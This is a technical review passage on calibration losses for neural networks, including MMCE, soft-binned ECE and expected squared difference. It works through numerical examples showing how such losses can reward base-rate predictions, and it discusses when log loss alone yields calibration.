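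MMCE has nevertheless stayed in use. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) adds it to the training of Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over their weights instead of single values. A separate calibration term may not always be necessary, though, because *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves that an ordinary penalty on the size of a model's weights can keep a closely related calibration measure small.

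### Theorem 1 and the claim of propriety

Kumar and colleagues prove in their first theorem that MMCE is zero if and only if the model is calibrated. They then wrongly claim that this "implies that MMCE is a proper scoring rule".

MMCE is computed over pairs of examples, so it isn't strictly a scoring rule, which takes one report and one outcome. It could still be called proper in a weaker sense, because the true probabilities achieve its lowest possible value. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) seems to use this weaker sense when it lists ECE as a proper scoring rule that is "not strict". The label is still misleading for a training objective, which should make the true probabilities score better than the alternatives.

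The base-rate reporter shows what is missing. Its report is always 0.6, so f(r) is the same number, f(0.6), for every question, and

E[(c − 0.6) f(0.6)] = f(0.6) × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0

whatever f is. The test functions depend only on the report, so none of them can single out the stronger half of the questions. A function that could look at the question itself, and was 1 on the stronger half and 0 on the weaker, would give 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

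Before introducing MMCE, the paper describes a model that always predicts the most common class, with confidence equal to that class's frequency, and notes that this model has an ECE of zero without being accurate. Since MMCE cannot exceed ECE, the model's MMCE must also be zero.

No choice of kernel can avoid this problem. Błasiok and colleagues require a calibration measure to be zero for every calibrated forecaster, which includes both the informed reporter and the base-rate reporter. A strictly proper score has to give the informed reporter a better result, so a measure that meets their requirement cannot be strictly proper.

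Later papers have made the terms more confusing. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) extends the definition of a score, then shows that the square of a more general kernel error, which includes MMCE as a special case, is a "strictly proper calibration error". *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) uses the same framework but calls the kernel error proper and not strictly proper. Both labels describe only how well the measure detects miscalibration, so a forecaster who always reports the base rate still gets an error of zero.

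### What MMCE alone rewards

Suppose a training procedure minimizes only unweighted MMCE. Let the model report 0.6 + 0.3s on the stronger half of the questions and 0.6 − 0.3s on the weaker half. At s = 0 it is the base-rate reporter, and at s = 1 it is the informed reporter.

The average error is 0.3(1 − s) on the stronger half and −0.3(1 − s) on the weaker. The two reports are 0.6s apart, so the kernel between them is exp(−0.6s/0.4) = exp(−1.5s). Half of the pairs come from within one half of the questions and half join the two, which gives

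MMCE² = ½ × 0.09(1 − s)² − ½ × 0.09(1 − s)² exp(−1.5s)

= 0.045(1 − s)² (1 − exp(−1.5s))

The factor (1 − s)² is zero when the reports are true, and the last factor is zero when the two reports are equal, because the opposite errors then cancel completely. MMCE is therefore zero at both points, and between them it rises to a peak near s = 0.29.

| s | Reports (stronger, weaker half) | ECE | MMCE | Brier score |
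|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.03 | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| 0.29 | 0.687, 0.513 | 0.21 | 0.089 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.077 | 0.1725 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 1.17 | 0.95, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.1525 |

Gradient descent moves downhill, so where it ends depends on where it starts. The overconfident reporter, at s = 1.17, moves to the true probabilities, and so does an underconfident one that starts at 0.75 and 0.45. But a model that starts at 0.66 and 0.54, below the peak, ends up reporting the base rate of 0.6 for everything. Training lowers its MMCE from 0.086 to zero but removes its limited ability to tell the halves apart, and its Brier score worsens from 0.208 to 0.240. A model that has the halves the wrong way round, with reports of 0.3 and 0.9, also ends at the base rate.

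Below the peak, moving the two reports together lowers MMCE faster than moving each toward its correct value. This affects training from scratch, because a new network usually gives similar reports for all inputs. If both reports start near 0.5, gradient descent raises their average to 0.6 and closes any small gap between them.

ECE has the same two zeros, but it jumps as soon as the reports differ and then falls steadily towards the truth. A training procedure that could follow the population ECE would therefore move away from the base rate, even if it started very close. MMCE removes the jump, which makes calibration error trainable but also creates a slope down to the base rate.

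A good measure of distance from calibration must be low near every calibrated forecaster, however uninformative its forecasts are, so the smooth slope is not a defect in MMCE as a measurement. Błasiok and colleagues define a forecaster's distance from calibration as the average change in its reports needed to reach the nearest calibrated forecaster. Reports of 0.61 and 0.59 need to move by only 0.01 to both become 0.6, so an ECE of 0.29 greatly exaggerates their distance. Błasiok and colleagues also prove that MMCE with the Laplacian kernel is small when this distance is small and large when it is large, within known limits, and that the Gaussian kernel lacks this guarantee.

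Changing the kernel's width moves the peak but cannot remove it. With a width of 0.04 instead of 0.4, the peak is near s = 0.13, so only models whose reports are closer together than about 0.64 and 0.56 move to the base rate. With a very wide kernel, the peak approaches s = 1/3.

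## 2021 to 2025: Soft-binned calibration losses and their results

MMCE made calibration error trainable by replacing bins with a kernel. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain et al., 2021) kept the bins but let each prediction belong partly to more than one. The resulting soft-binned ECE has a usable gradient and stays close to the binned ECE that most papers report.

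### How soft bins work

An ordinary bin contains a report entirely or not at all. With soft bins, every report belongs partly to every bin, and its memberships add up to 1. If bin j has its centre at mⱼ, the membership of report r in that bin is

uⱼ(r) = exp(−(r − mⱼ)²/T) / sum over all bins k of exp(−(r − mₖ)²/T)

In other words, it is a softmax of −(r − mⱼ)²/T. The parameter T, also called a temperature, controls the softness of the bins and is unrelated to temperature scaling.

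Suppose there are two bins, centred on 0.25 and 0.75, and T is 0.1. A report of 0.6 is 0.35 from the lower centre and 0.15 from the upper one. The two exponentials are exp(−1.225) = 0.294 and exp(−0.225) = 0.799, so the report's membership is 0.27 in the lower bin and 0.73 in the upper. If the report rises to 0.61, its upper membership rises smoothly to 0.75.

Lowering T to 0.01 puts more than 99.99% of the 0.6 report in the upper bin, which is nearly the same as ordinary binning. Raising T to 1 splits the report almost evenly between the two bins. With 15 bins, a report at the centre of the middle bin belongs entirely to that bin when T is 0.0001, but when T is 0.01 the middle bin gets only 38% of it and each neighbouring bin gets 24%.

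Each soft bin has a size (the sum of its memberships), an accuracy Aⱼ and an average confidence Cⱼ, both weighted by membership. The rest is the usual formula:

soft-binned ECE = sum over bins of (size of bin j / N) × |Aⱼ − Cⱼ|

In the two-bin example, the overconfident reporter's upper bin has accuracy 0.857 and confidence 0.900, and its lower bin has accuracy 0.307 and confidence 0.258. The bins hold 53% and 47% of the total membership, so the soft-binned ECE is 0.046, slightly below the true ECE of 0.05.

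The size of each bin cancels out of this formula, which leaves, for each bin, the absolute value of the average of (c − r) uⱼ(r), where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The memberships are a fixed set of test functions of the report, like those behind MMCE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also notes the resemblance to kernel measures. The base-rate reporter scores zero for the same reason as before. In the two-bin example, reports of 0.61 and 0.59 have an ECE of 0.29 but a soft-binned ECE of 0.011, and merging them lowers the soft-binned ECE further. Smoothing the bins thus makes the loss fall gradually as reports move toward the base rate, as the kernel did.

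Karandikar and colleagues trained with a variant that compares each individual report, instead of the bin's average report, with the bin's accuracy. Unlike population ECE, this variant can also penalize calibrated reports. With the two bins above and absolute gaps, the informed reporter scores 0.074, because the upper bin includes a few answers from the weaker half. The base-rate reporter still scores zero, so reporting the base rate scores better than reporting the true probabilities. With 15 bins, reports of 0.9 and 0.3 no longer mix, but a calibrated forecaster whose reports spread evenly from 0 to 1 would still score roughly 0.06 at T = 0.01.

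### Interleaved training

Once a network has memorized its training set, a calibration loss computed on that set provides little useful signal. Suppose a network reports 0.99 confidence for every answer and is right on all its training questions but on only 78% of new ones. It looks underconfident by 0.01 on the training set, so a calibration loss would push its confidence up, even though it is overconfident by 0.21 on new questions.

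Karandikar and colleagues therefore divide the training data in a method they call interleaved training. The network minimizes log loss on the larger part and the calibration loss on the smaller part, where it still makes mistakes. This avoids the distortion that class weights introduced into MMCE, but leaves fewer examples for learning the task.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Karandikar and colleagues trained their models on the sum of a primary loss, a constant times a secondary, calibration-related loss, and a penalty on large weights. They crossed several primary losses with several secondary ones and averaged the results for each combination over ten runs. Their ECE is the root mean square version, with equal numbers of cases in each bin.

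Focal loss, one of the primary losses, multiplies log loss by a power of one minus the probability given to the right answer, so that confident right answers count for less. It is not a proper score, because reporting the true probability does not always minimize the expected loss. For a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.9 and a power of 3, expected loss is lowest when the model reports about 0.65.

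| Training loss, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 78.7% | 9.10% |
| Log loss + MMCE | 77.2% | 4.77% |
| Log loss + soft-binned ECE | 77.7% | 6.86% |
| Focal loss | 78.3% | 4.66% |
| Focal loss + soft-binned ECE | 78.6% | 2.30% |
| Focal loss + soft AvUC | 78.1% | 1.57% |

The paper's other new loss, Soft AvUC, penalizes uncertainty on right answers and certainty on wrong ones, so it does not measure calibration alone.

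The abstract reports an 82% reduction in ECE with a 0.7% relative loss of accuracy. That figure compares the last row with the first, so it reflects a change of primary loss as well as the addition of a secondary one, and the secondary loss is soft AvUC, not soft-binned ECE. Switching from log loss to focal loss alone halves the ECE. Adding soft-binned ECE to log loss reduces the ECE by a quarter, less than MMCE does. Adding soft-binned ECE to focal loss halves the ECE again, apparently by correcting the underconfidence that focal loss produces.

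Selection also partly explains the small loss of accuracy, because the paper reports the runs with the lowest ECE among those with accuracy close to the best. On ImageNet, adding soft-binned ECE to log loss lowered ECE from 3.81% to 3.11% and accuracy from 75.8% to 74.7%. Temperature scaling alone lowered ECE to 2.17% without changing any predicted classes.

### Soft-binned ECE as a way to set a temperature

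Karandikar and colleagues also used soft-binned ECE after training, to choose the temperature in temperature scaling. The usual choice, which minimizes log loss, sometimes made ECE worse. For the CIFAR-100 network trained with focal loss and soft-binned ECE, it raised ECE from 2.30% to 5.16%. Choosing the temperature by soft-binned ECE gave better results in most of their comparisons, including those on corrupted images.

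Tuning a single temperature on a calibration error is much safer than training a whole network on it. A single temperature can't turn the overconfident reporter into the base-rate reporter. Very high temperatures move both of its reports to 0.5, where the ECE is 0.1, so the lowest ECE comes from a moderate temperature that keeps the two reports different. This protection fails if the base rate is 0.5, because reporting 0.5 every time then gives an ECE of 0.

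The benefit looks small in later work. *h-calibration* (2025) compares about twenty recalibration methods and gives an ECE of 0.0174 for the soft-binned method and 0.0178 for ordinary temperature scaling. On an estimate that smooths over reports instead of using bins, ordinary temperature scaling has a slightly lower error, 0.0180 compared with 0.0193.

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses a smoothed soft-binned ECE to fit a temperature that varies from case to case. It argues that log loss is noisy on a small validation set because each answer is either right or wrong, and that averaging within soft bins reduces the noise. But a temperature that varies between cases can merge reports that a single temperature would keep apart, so the method loses some of the protection just described.

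### Tuning label smoothing on held-out data

In *Meta-Calibration*, Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021) doubted that a calibration term in the training loss would help, because networks are usually well calibrated on their training data. They instead used a calibration term to tune the training procedure.

Their measure, differentiable ECE, uses soft bins and a smoothed version of accuracy. The smoothed accuracy is based on an estimate of the right category's rank among the network's scores. It is 1 if the category ranks first, 0 if it ranks second or lower, and in between if the scores are close. They tuned label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the right category. With 100 categories and smoothing of 0.05, the target is 0.9505 instead of 1, which limits the network's confidence.

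Training repeats three steps:

1. Update the network on a training batch, using log loss with smoothed labels.
2. Compute differentiable ECE on a batch of held-out images.
3. Adjust the smoothing in the direction that would have made step 1 produce a lower error in step 2.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 wrong answers | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 wrong answers | CIFAR-100 ECE |
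|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, no smoothing | 4.99% | 4.23% | 22.85% | 8.79% |
| Smoothing tuned by differentiable ECE | 5.17% | 1.37% | 24.04% | 3.43% |
| Smoothing tuned by log loss | 5.17% | 1.54% | 24.27% | 4.66% |
| Smoothing tuned by MMCE | 5.30% | 37.69% | 23.94% | 26.14% |
| Differentiable ECE added to training loss | 10.24% | 3.80% | 29.49% | 4.40% |

Tuning the smoothing by held-out log loss achieved 94% of the ECE reduction on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100. Most of the gain therefore came from tuning on held-out images, which works nearly as well with a proper score as with a calibration error.

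Adding differentiable ECE directly to the training loss doubled the number of wrong answers on CIFAR-10. Part of the reason may be that differentiable ECE smooths accuracy, so training can change accuracy through its gradient. When a bin is underconfident, training can then reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy by making right answers wrong. Soft-binned ECE treats accuracy as fixed, so it doesn't have this problem.

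The MMCE row shows that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network's confidence is right. Those networks were about as accurate as the others, but their confidence was off by 38 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

Bohdal and colleagues also retested soft-binned ECE on ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. Adding it to log loss lowered ECE for all four combinations of network and dataset, though only from 12.56% to 12.04% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Adding it to focal loss lowered ECE for ResNet-18 but raised it for ResNet-50, from 1.48% to 1.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.78% to 5.47% on CIFAR-100. These results support combining it with focal loss much less strongly than the original results did. However, Bohdal and colleagues were promoting a rival measure, and they did not list error rates for these runs.

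### A loss with no bins or kernel to choose

Soft-binned ECE needs a number of bins and a temperature, and MMCE needs a kernel width. Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023), in *ESD*, proposed the expected squared difference, which has no such settings. For any threshold a, let

d(a) = E[(c − r), counted only where r ≤ a]

The expected squared difference is the average of d(a)², where a is drawn from the model's reports. It is zero exactly when the model is calibrated. For the overconfident reporter, a threshold of 0.25 selects only the weaker half of the questions, where the average error is 0.05, so d is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. At a threshold of 0.95, the errors of the two halves cancel, so d is 0. The expected squared difference is therefore ½ × 0.025², or about 0.0003. On a batch, d is a noisy average and squaring it inflates the result, so Yoon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise.

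A model that always reports the base rate also gets zero on this measure. But the comparison r ≤ a is either true or false and has no gradient, so the training gradient doesn't reflect that moving two reports together would let their errors cancel. In the running example, a model that starts with reports of 0.66 and 0.54 moves towards 0.9 and 0.3 under this measure, whereas under MMCE both reports move to 0.6.

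Yoon and colleagues compared the three losses on four image datasets and two sets of sentence pairs, SNLI and ANLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They used interleaved training throughout, with a tenth of the training data set aside for the calibration loss. For MMCE, they used the unweighted version. The table shows ECE in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Log loss | + MMCE | + soft-binned ECE | + expected squared difference | Log loss, then temperature scaling |
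|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.49 | 4.92 | 4.86 | 3.08 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.8 | 13.9 | 14.7 | 13.6 | 5.74 |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 10.3 | 3.83 | 4.28 | 1.80 | 2.51 |
| SNLI | 4.20 | 1.11 | 1.82 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| ANLI | 35.9 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 28.8 | 4.16 |

Training with the expected squared difference gave the lowest ECE of the three calibration losses every time. Soft-binned ECE beat MMCE only on CIFAR-10, and by less than the variation between runs. Plain log loss followed by temperature scaling gave lower ECE and higher accuracy than soft-binned training on all six datasets. Temperature scaling after training with a calibration loss usually did slightly better still, but with the expected squared difference, the improvement over log loss with temperature scaling was always less than one percentage point.

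Yoon and colleagues also tried ordinary ECE, with hard bins, as a secondary loss, which most of the literature had assumed would not work. On CIFAR-100 it reduced ECE from 22.4% to 14.6% with batches of 512, but only to 21.0% with batches of 128, where each bin holds too few answers for a reliable average. The gradient inside each bin seems to be enough when batches are large. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) had less success when it used ECE directly to fit a recalibration step, because training was unstable without further regularization.

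### What accuracy and ECE leave out

The main results in these three papers are accuracy and calibration error, with no Brier score or log loss. On CIFAR-100, focal loss with soft-binned ECE gives an accuracy of 78.6% and a calibration error of 2.3%. A network with the same accuracy that reported a confidence of 0.763 for every image would have the same calibration error and a Brier score of 0.169. A network that was right on 95% of an easier 70% of images and about 40% of the rest, and reported confidence 0.023 below its accuracy on each group, would also match both figures, but its Brier score would be 0.106.

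None of these networks shows signs of having collapsed to a single report. Karandikar and colleagues plot accuracy against confidence for the CIFAR-100 networks, and the curves follow the diagonal closely, which a constant report could not produce. But the curves don't show how many images received each confidence, so they would not reveal a partial loss of resolution. Comparing accuracies doesn't help much either. In *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025), ResNet-50 accuracies on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 94.3% to 95.1% across seven training losses.

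Marx, Zalouk and Ermon (2023), in *Calibration by Distribution Matching*, report a proper score for part of their work. Their kernel loss, of which MMCE is a special case, compares real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the forecasts. This comparison can depend on the forecast alone or on other information. For five tasks with numerical outcomes, they made the comparison depend on the input, so the loss, unlike MMCE, can detect information withheld from the forecast.

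The table shows log loss on test data, averaged over 50 runs. For numerical outcomes, log loss uses probability densities and can be negative.

| Task | Log loss training | Log loss training, then recalibration | Log loss + kernel loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | −0.716 | −0.387 | −0.778 |
| Blog | 0.997 | 0.624 | 0.957 |
| Medical spending | 1.535 | 1.808 | 1.532 |
| Superconductivity | 3.375 | 3.707 | 3.269 |
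| Facebook comments | 0.634 | 0.734 | 0.605 |

The kernel loss improved both log loss and calibration error on every task. This is stronger evidence than any of the image results that adding a calibration term need not make predictions less informative. Recalibration after training worsened log loss on four tasks, though it lowered calibration error on three of them.

For classification, Marx and colleagues report accuracy, ECE and entropy, treating low entropy as a sign of informative forecasts. Entropy is not a proper score, because it depends only on the forecasts and not on the outcomes. On a breast cancer dataset, their loss lowered ECE from 0.194 to 0.052 and average entropy from 0.453 to 0.006. An entropy that low means the model's average confidence was above 99.5%, but it was right on only 95.8% of cases, so it gave some wrong answers with near certainty. Only a proper score could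 show whether its forecasts had improved. On a heart disease dataset, adding a calibration loss by Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022) lowered ECE from 0.373 to 0.304 while accuracy fell from 55.9% to 50.0%.

*How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) reports the Brier score and log loss for an image-and-text model that several parties train without pooling their data. Fine-tuning the model's main network with DoRA matched or beat the alternatives without any extra calibration loss. The paper presents both scores as calibration metrics, although they also reward resolution.

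## 2018 to 2025: What adding log loss restores, and whether log loss is enough

Developers who train on a calibration error nearly always add it to another loss, usually log loss:

objective = log loss + λ × calibration error

Researchers who combine log loss with a calibration error choose the relative weight λ of the two terms, typically on held-out data. Calibration error cannot distinguish the informed reporter from one who always reports the base rate, so log loss has to, and how well it does depends on λ. If log loss can make this distinction, the calibration term may be unnecessary.

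### Only the true probabilities minimize the sum

Here the true probabilities are the chances of a right answer given everything the model can distinguish, 0.9 and 0.3 in the running example. Only these reports minimize log loss. They are also calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. Any other reports have a higher log loss and at least as high a calibration error, so their sum is higher for every finite λ.

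Adding log loss distinguishes the informed reporter from the base-rate reporter, which calibration error alone does not. The base-rate reporter's sum is higher by 0.205 nats at every λ. This gap comes entirely from log loss, because the calibration term is the same for both.

The sum is still not a scoring rule, because the best report for one question can depend on the reports for others. The model in the earlier example reported 0.7 for ten answers, eight of them right, and then gave an eleventh that it knew to be wrong. Falsely reporting 0.7 for that answer, instead of 0, lowers ECE by 0.064 and raises the average log loss by 0.109. If the model cannot revise its earlier reports, the false report gives the lower sum once λ exceeds 1.7.

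### λ changes the order of imperfect models

Real networks do not learn the true probabilities, so it matters how the objective ranks imperfect models. The table gives log loss + λ × ECE for the three reporters.

| Reporter | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Overconfident | 0.482 | 0.532 | 0.682 | 0.982 |
| Base-rate | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

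The overconfident reporter scores worse than the base-rate reporter when λ exceeds 0.1915/0.05, or about 3.8. The threshold is about 6.0 with MMCE in place of ECE, and 1.75 with the Brier score in place of log loss, so a value of λ that is small enough for one pair of losses may be too large for another.

The order changes because log loss already includes a calibration term. Adding a second one gives miscalibration more weight than log loss does, while missing knowledge still counts only once. This happens even if the added term is log loss's own calibration term, which is 0.0135 nats for the overconfident reporter. In that case, the base-rate reporter scores better than the overconfident one when λ exceeds about 14.

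### A trap at the base rate

Training moves in small steps, so a model can also get stuck at a poor solution that is better than everything near it. In the earlier example, the reports are 0.6 + 0.3s on the stronger half and 0.6 − 0.3s on the weaker half, moving from the base rate at s = 0 to the true probabilities at s = 1.

The slope of log loss with respect to the report r is (r − p)/(r(1 − r)). At the base rate, this is −0.3/0.24 = −1.25 for the stronger half and +1.25 for the weaker half. As s rises, the stronger half's report rises by 0.3 per unit of s and the weaker half's falls by 0.3, so log loss falls at a rate of 1.25 × 0.3 = 0.375. Minimizing log loss alone therefore moves the model away from the base rate.

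MMCE² rises along the same path at a rate of 0.045 × 1.5 = 0.0675. If λ multiplies MMCE², the two effects balance at λ = 0.375/0.0675, or about 5.6. For larger λ, the base rate is a local minimum, and a model that starts close enough to it will stay there.

Most papers add MMCE itself rather than its square. Near the base rate, MMCE is about 0.26√s, which has infinite slope at s = 0, so the base rate is a local minimum for every positive λ. But when λ is small, training is pulled back to the base rate only from very close to it. The table shows how far apart the two reports must be for training to move towards the truth along this path.

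| Objective | Reports at the edge of the trap |
|---|---|
| Log loss + 0.2 × MMCE | 0.601, 0.599 |
| Log loss + 1 × MMCE | 0.621, 0.579 |
| Log loss + 4 × MMCE | 0.66, 0.54 |
| MMCE alone | 0.687, 0.513 |

At λ = 0.2, an ordinary training step would probably move the model out of the trap. At λ = 4, a model that has begun to distinguish the halves can lose that ability, even though the objective includes log loss. For soft-binned ECE with the two wide bins used earlier, the trap appears when λ exceeds about 1.5.

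### When no relabelling lowers the loss

The alternative is to train on log loss alone and rely on it for calibration. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok and colleagues work out when this is justified. They start from the exact result described earlier, that a forecaster is calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its forecasts lowers its expected loss under a strictly proper rule.

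To prove it, take the group of all cases with report r, and let f be the frequency of the event in that group. If f = r, then r is the best single label for the group, because the loss is proper. If f differs from r, relabelling r as f strictly lowers the group's loss. So a forecaster that no relabelling can improve must have f = r in every group, apart from groups with total probability zero.

A neural network cannot carry out every relabelling, since some jump wildly between neighbouring reports. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gentle ones, which replace r with r + η(r), where the adjustment η changes no faster than r does. (Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz.) The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in squared loss that a gentle relabelling can achieve. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, the largest value of E[(y − r)η(r)] over adjustments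 between −1 and 1 that obey the same limit, and prove that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

Both bounds follow from expanding the square:

E[(y − r − η)²] = E[(y − r)²] − 2E[(y − r)η] + E[η²]

The last term is never negative, so no adjustment saves more than twice the smooth calibration error, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let β be the smooth calibration error and let η be the function that attains it. Adjusting by βη saves 2β² − β²E[η²], which is at least β² because η² never exceeds 1.

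For the overconfident reporter, the best relabelling changes 0.95 to 0.9 and 0.25 to 0.3, which is gentle enough to be allowed. It lowers the squared loss by 0.0025, which is the gap, and the smooth calibration error is 0.0175. If a model instead reports 0.61 and 0.59, an unrestricted relabelling could move these to 0.9 and 0.3 and lower the loss by 0.084, but a gentle one can only spread them to 0.62 and 0.58, which lowers it by 0.0057. This model is nearly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it is close to the base-rate reporter, even though its reports show little of the difference between the 0.9 and 0.3 cases.

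Log loss needs a different version of the theorem because a report near 0 or 1 can make the loss arbitrarily large while the smooth calibration error stays small. Błasiok and colleagues therefore adjust the log odds instead of the probability, and prove similar bounds.

### Logistic regression and the calibrated constant

Minimizing log loss within a limited family of models does not guarantee calibration. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, says logistic regression is well calibrated because it optimizes log loss directly. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with one input, x. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3.

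The true probability of a positive case is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The best fit is about 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)), which rises from 0.19 to 0.81 between x = −1 and x = 1, where the true probability is 0.5.

| Model | ECE | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Best logistic curve | 0.118 | 0.424 |
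| True probabilities | 0 | 0.347 |

The constant 0.5 is in the logistic family and is perfectly calibrated, but log loss ranks the miscalibrated curve well ahead of it. The curve is more useful because it gives each value of x a different report, so relabelling the reports recovers the true probabilities exactly. Relabelling can't do this for the constant, which gives every x the same report. Adding ECE to the log loss with a weight of 2.3 or more would reverse the ranking.

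Larger families avoid the problem if they can represent a relabelled version of each of their own models. A deep network can do this approximately with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network is calibrated because its developers would already have found any improvement as simple as relabelling. They present this as a heuristic, not a proof about how networks train.

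A companion paper, *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), proves a stronger result about the best network of a given size. It considers tests that can use the input as well as the report. A forecaster that always reports the base rate can't be improved by relabelling its reports, but it fails such a test if a small network can identify the stronger half of the questions.

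Their theorem applies to a fixed small network size k and a fixed tolerance α. For all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, the n-node network with the lowest squared loss has an average error of at most √α on every test that a k-node network can compute. If the error on one of these tests were larger, adding the k-node network that computes it to the big network would lower the loss by more than α. The lowest achievable loss is between 0 and 1, so it can fall by more than α at only a limited number of sizes.

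With k = 100 and α = 0.01, the theorem excludes at most 10,200 network sizes and limits the error to 0.1. Minimizing a proper loss can therefore rule out both miscalibration and the base-rate reporter, which minimizing a calibration error cannot do. But the theorem applies to networks that reach the lowest loss for their size, and it does not show that ordinary training finds them.

### Training loss and test loss

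These results assume that training minimizes the loss on the whole population of cases. A network that memorizes a small dataset minimizes the loss only on its training cases. No relabelling would reduce the loss on those cases, but lower confidence would reduce it on new ones. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference between training cases and new cases to explain why image classifiers of the 2010s were overconfident, while models that see a huge dataset about once are often calibrated.

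The explanation can be tested on language models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is 70% confident by this measure on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording of its top answer would reduce its log loss. A model trained on log loss should therefore have learned to make this correction, provided it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

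They ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models trained further to follow instructions were not, and they were usually overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned with log loss were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between answers, a method that does not use a proper loss.

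Models also lost calibration on the mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step, as the theory allows, because a model cannot easily predict its final answer before working it out. Base models became underconfident. On one set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and models with under a billion parameters were very well calibrated. So log loss can produce calibration at widely different levels of knowledge.

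### Ordinary regularization

Networks that do overfit need some form of regularization, but it need not be a calibration term. Błasiok and colleagues consider training that minimizes squared loss plus w times a measure of the model's complexity. If a gentle relabelling adds at most 1 to the complexity, the model that minimizes this total has a post-processing gap of at most w, because a relabelling that reduced the squared loss by more than w would also reduce the total. The smooth calibration error is then at most √w.

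*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) replaces the abstract complexity with the standard L2 penalty and the population with a finite training set. The penalty grows with the squared size of the fitted function. The paper proves guarantees for kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training cases. The best guarantee requires the family to contain its own relabelled models. The Laplacian kernel meets this requirement with one input, as when recalibrating a single score, but not with several inputs.

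Their guarantee for several inputs is numerically weak. Even with a million training cases and the best choice of w, it ensures only that the smooth calibration error is at most about 0.38. The penalty also has to be moderate, because too small a penalty lets the model overfit and too large a penalty prevents it from fitting the data.

In their experiment with kernel logistic regression, calibration error rose as the penalty became too strong, then fell back towards zero at extreme strengths, where the model reported the base rate for every case. A developer who tuned the penalty on calibration error alone could choose such a model, whereas held-out log loss would rule it out.

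*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) compares two ways of tuning the penalty in logistic regression. Tuning it on held-out loss gave better calibration than tuning it on the number of errors. But the true probabilities varied more among cases given the same predicted probability, so the loss-tuned model's probabilities for individual cases were not necessarily better.

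### Refine first, then calibrate

Even when log loss is the only objective, it combines calibration and knowledge in a single number. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, tracked the two parts separately while training a network on CIFAR-10 and found that each part reached its lowest value at a different time. Developers usually keep the version of a network with the lowest log loss on held-out data. When the two parts reach their minimums at different times, that version is a compromise that minimizes neither.

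Suppose training produces an early and a late version of a model. The early version is calibrated, with reports of 0.87 and 0.33, but it puts 5% of each half of the questions in the wrong half. The late version sorts the questions perfectly but is overconfident, with reports of 0.98 and 0.2.

| Version | ECE | Log loss | Log loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
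| Late | 0.09 | 0.524 | 0.468 |

Log loss is lower for the early version, and adding a calibration error widens the gap. But the late version is better once recalibrated. Berta and colleagues therefore propose choosing the version with the lowest held-out loss after temperature scaling, and then applying that temperature. This works because the calibration term is the loss that the best relabelling removes, as in Siegert's version of Murphy's partition. Berta and colleagues prove that this equality holds for every proper loss and any number of categories.

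They also explain why the two parts need not reach their minimum together. In logistic regression on two bell-shaped classes, the direction of the weights determines how well the model separates the classes, and their length determines how extreme its predicted probabilities are. The model is calibrated only when the length matches the quality of the separation. Changing the temperature changes only the length, so it can remove all the calibration error in this setting.

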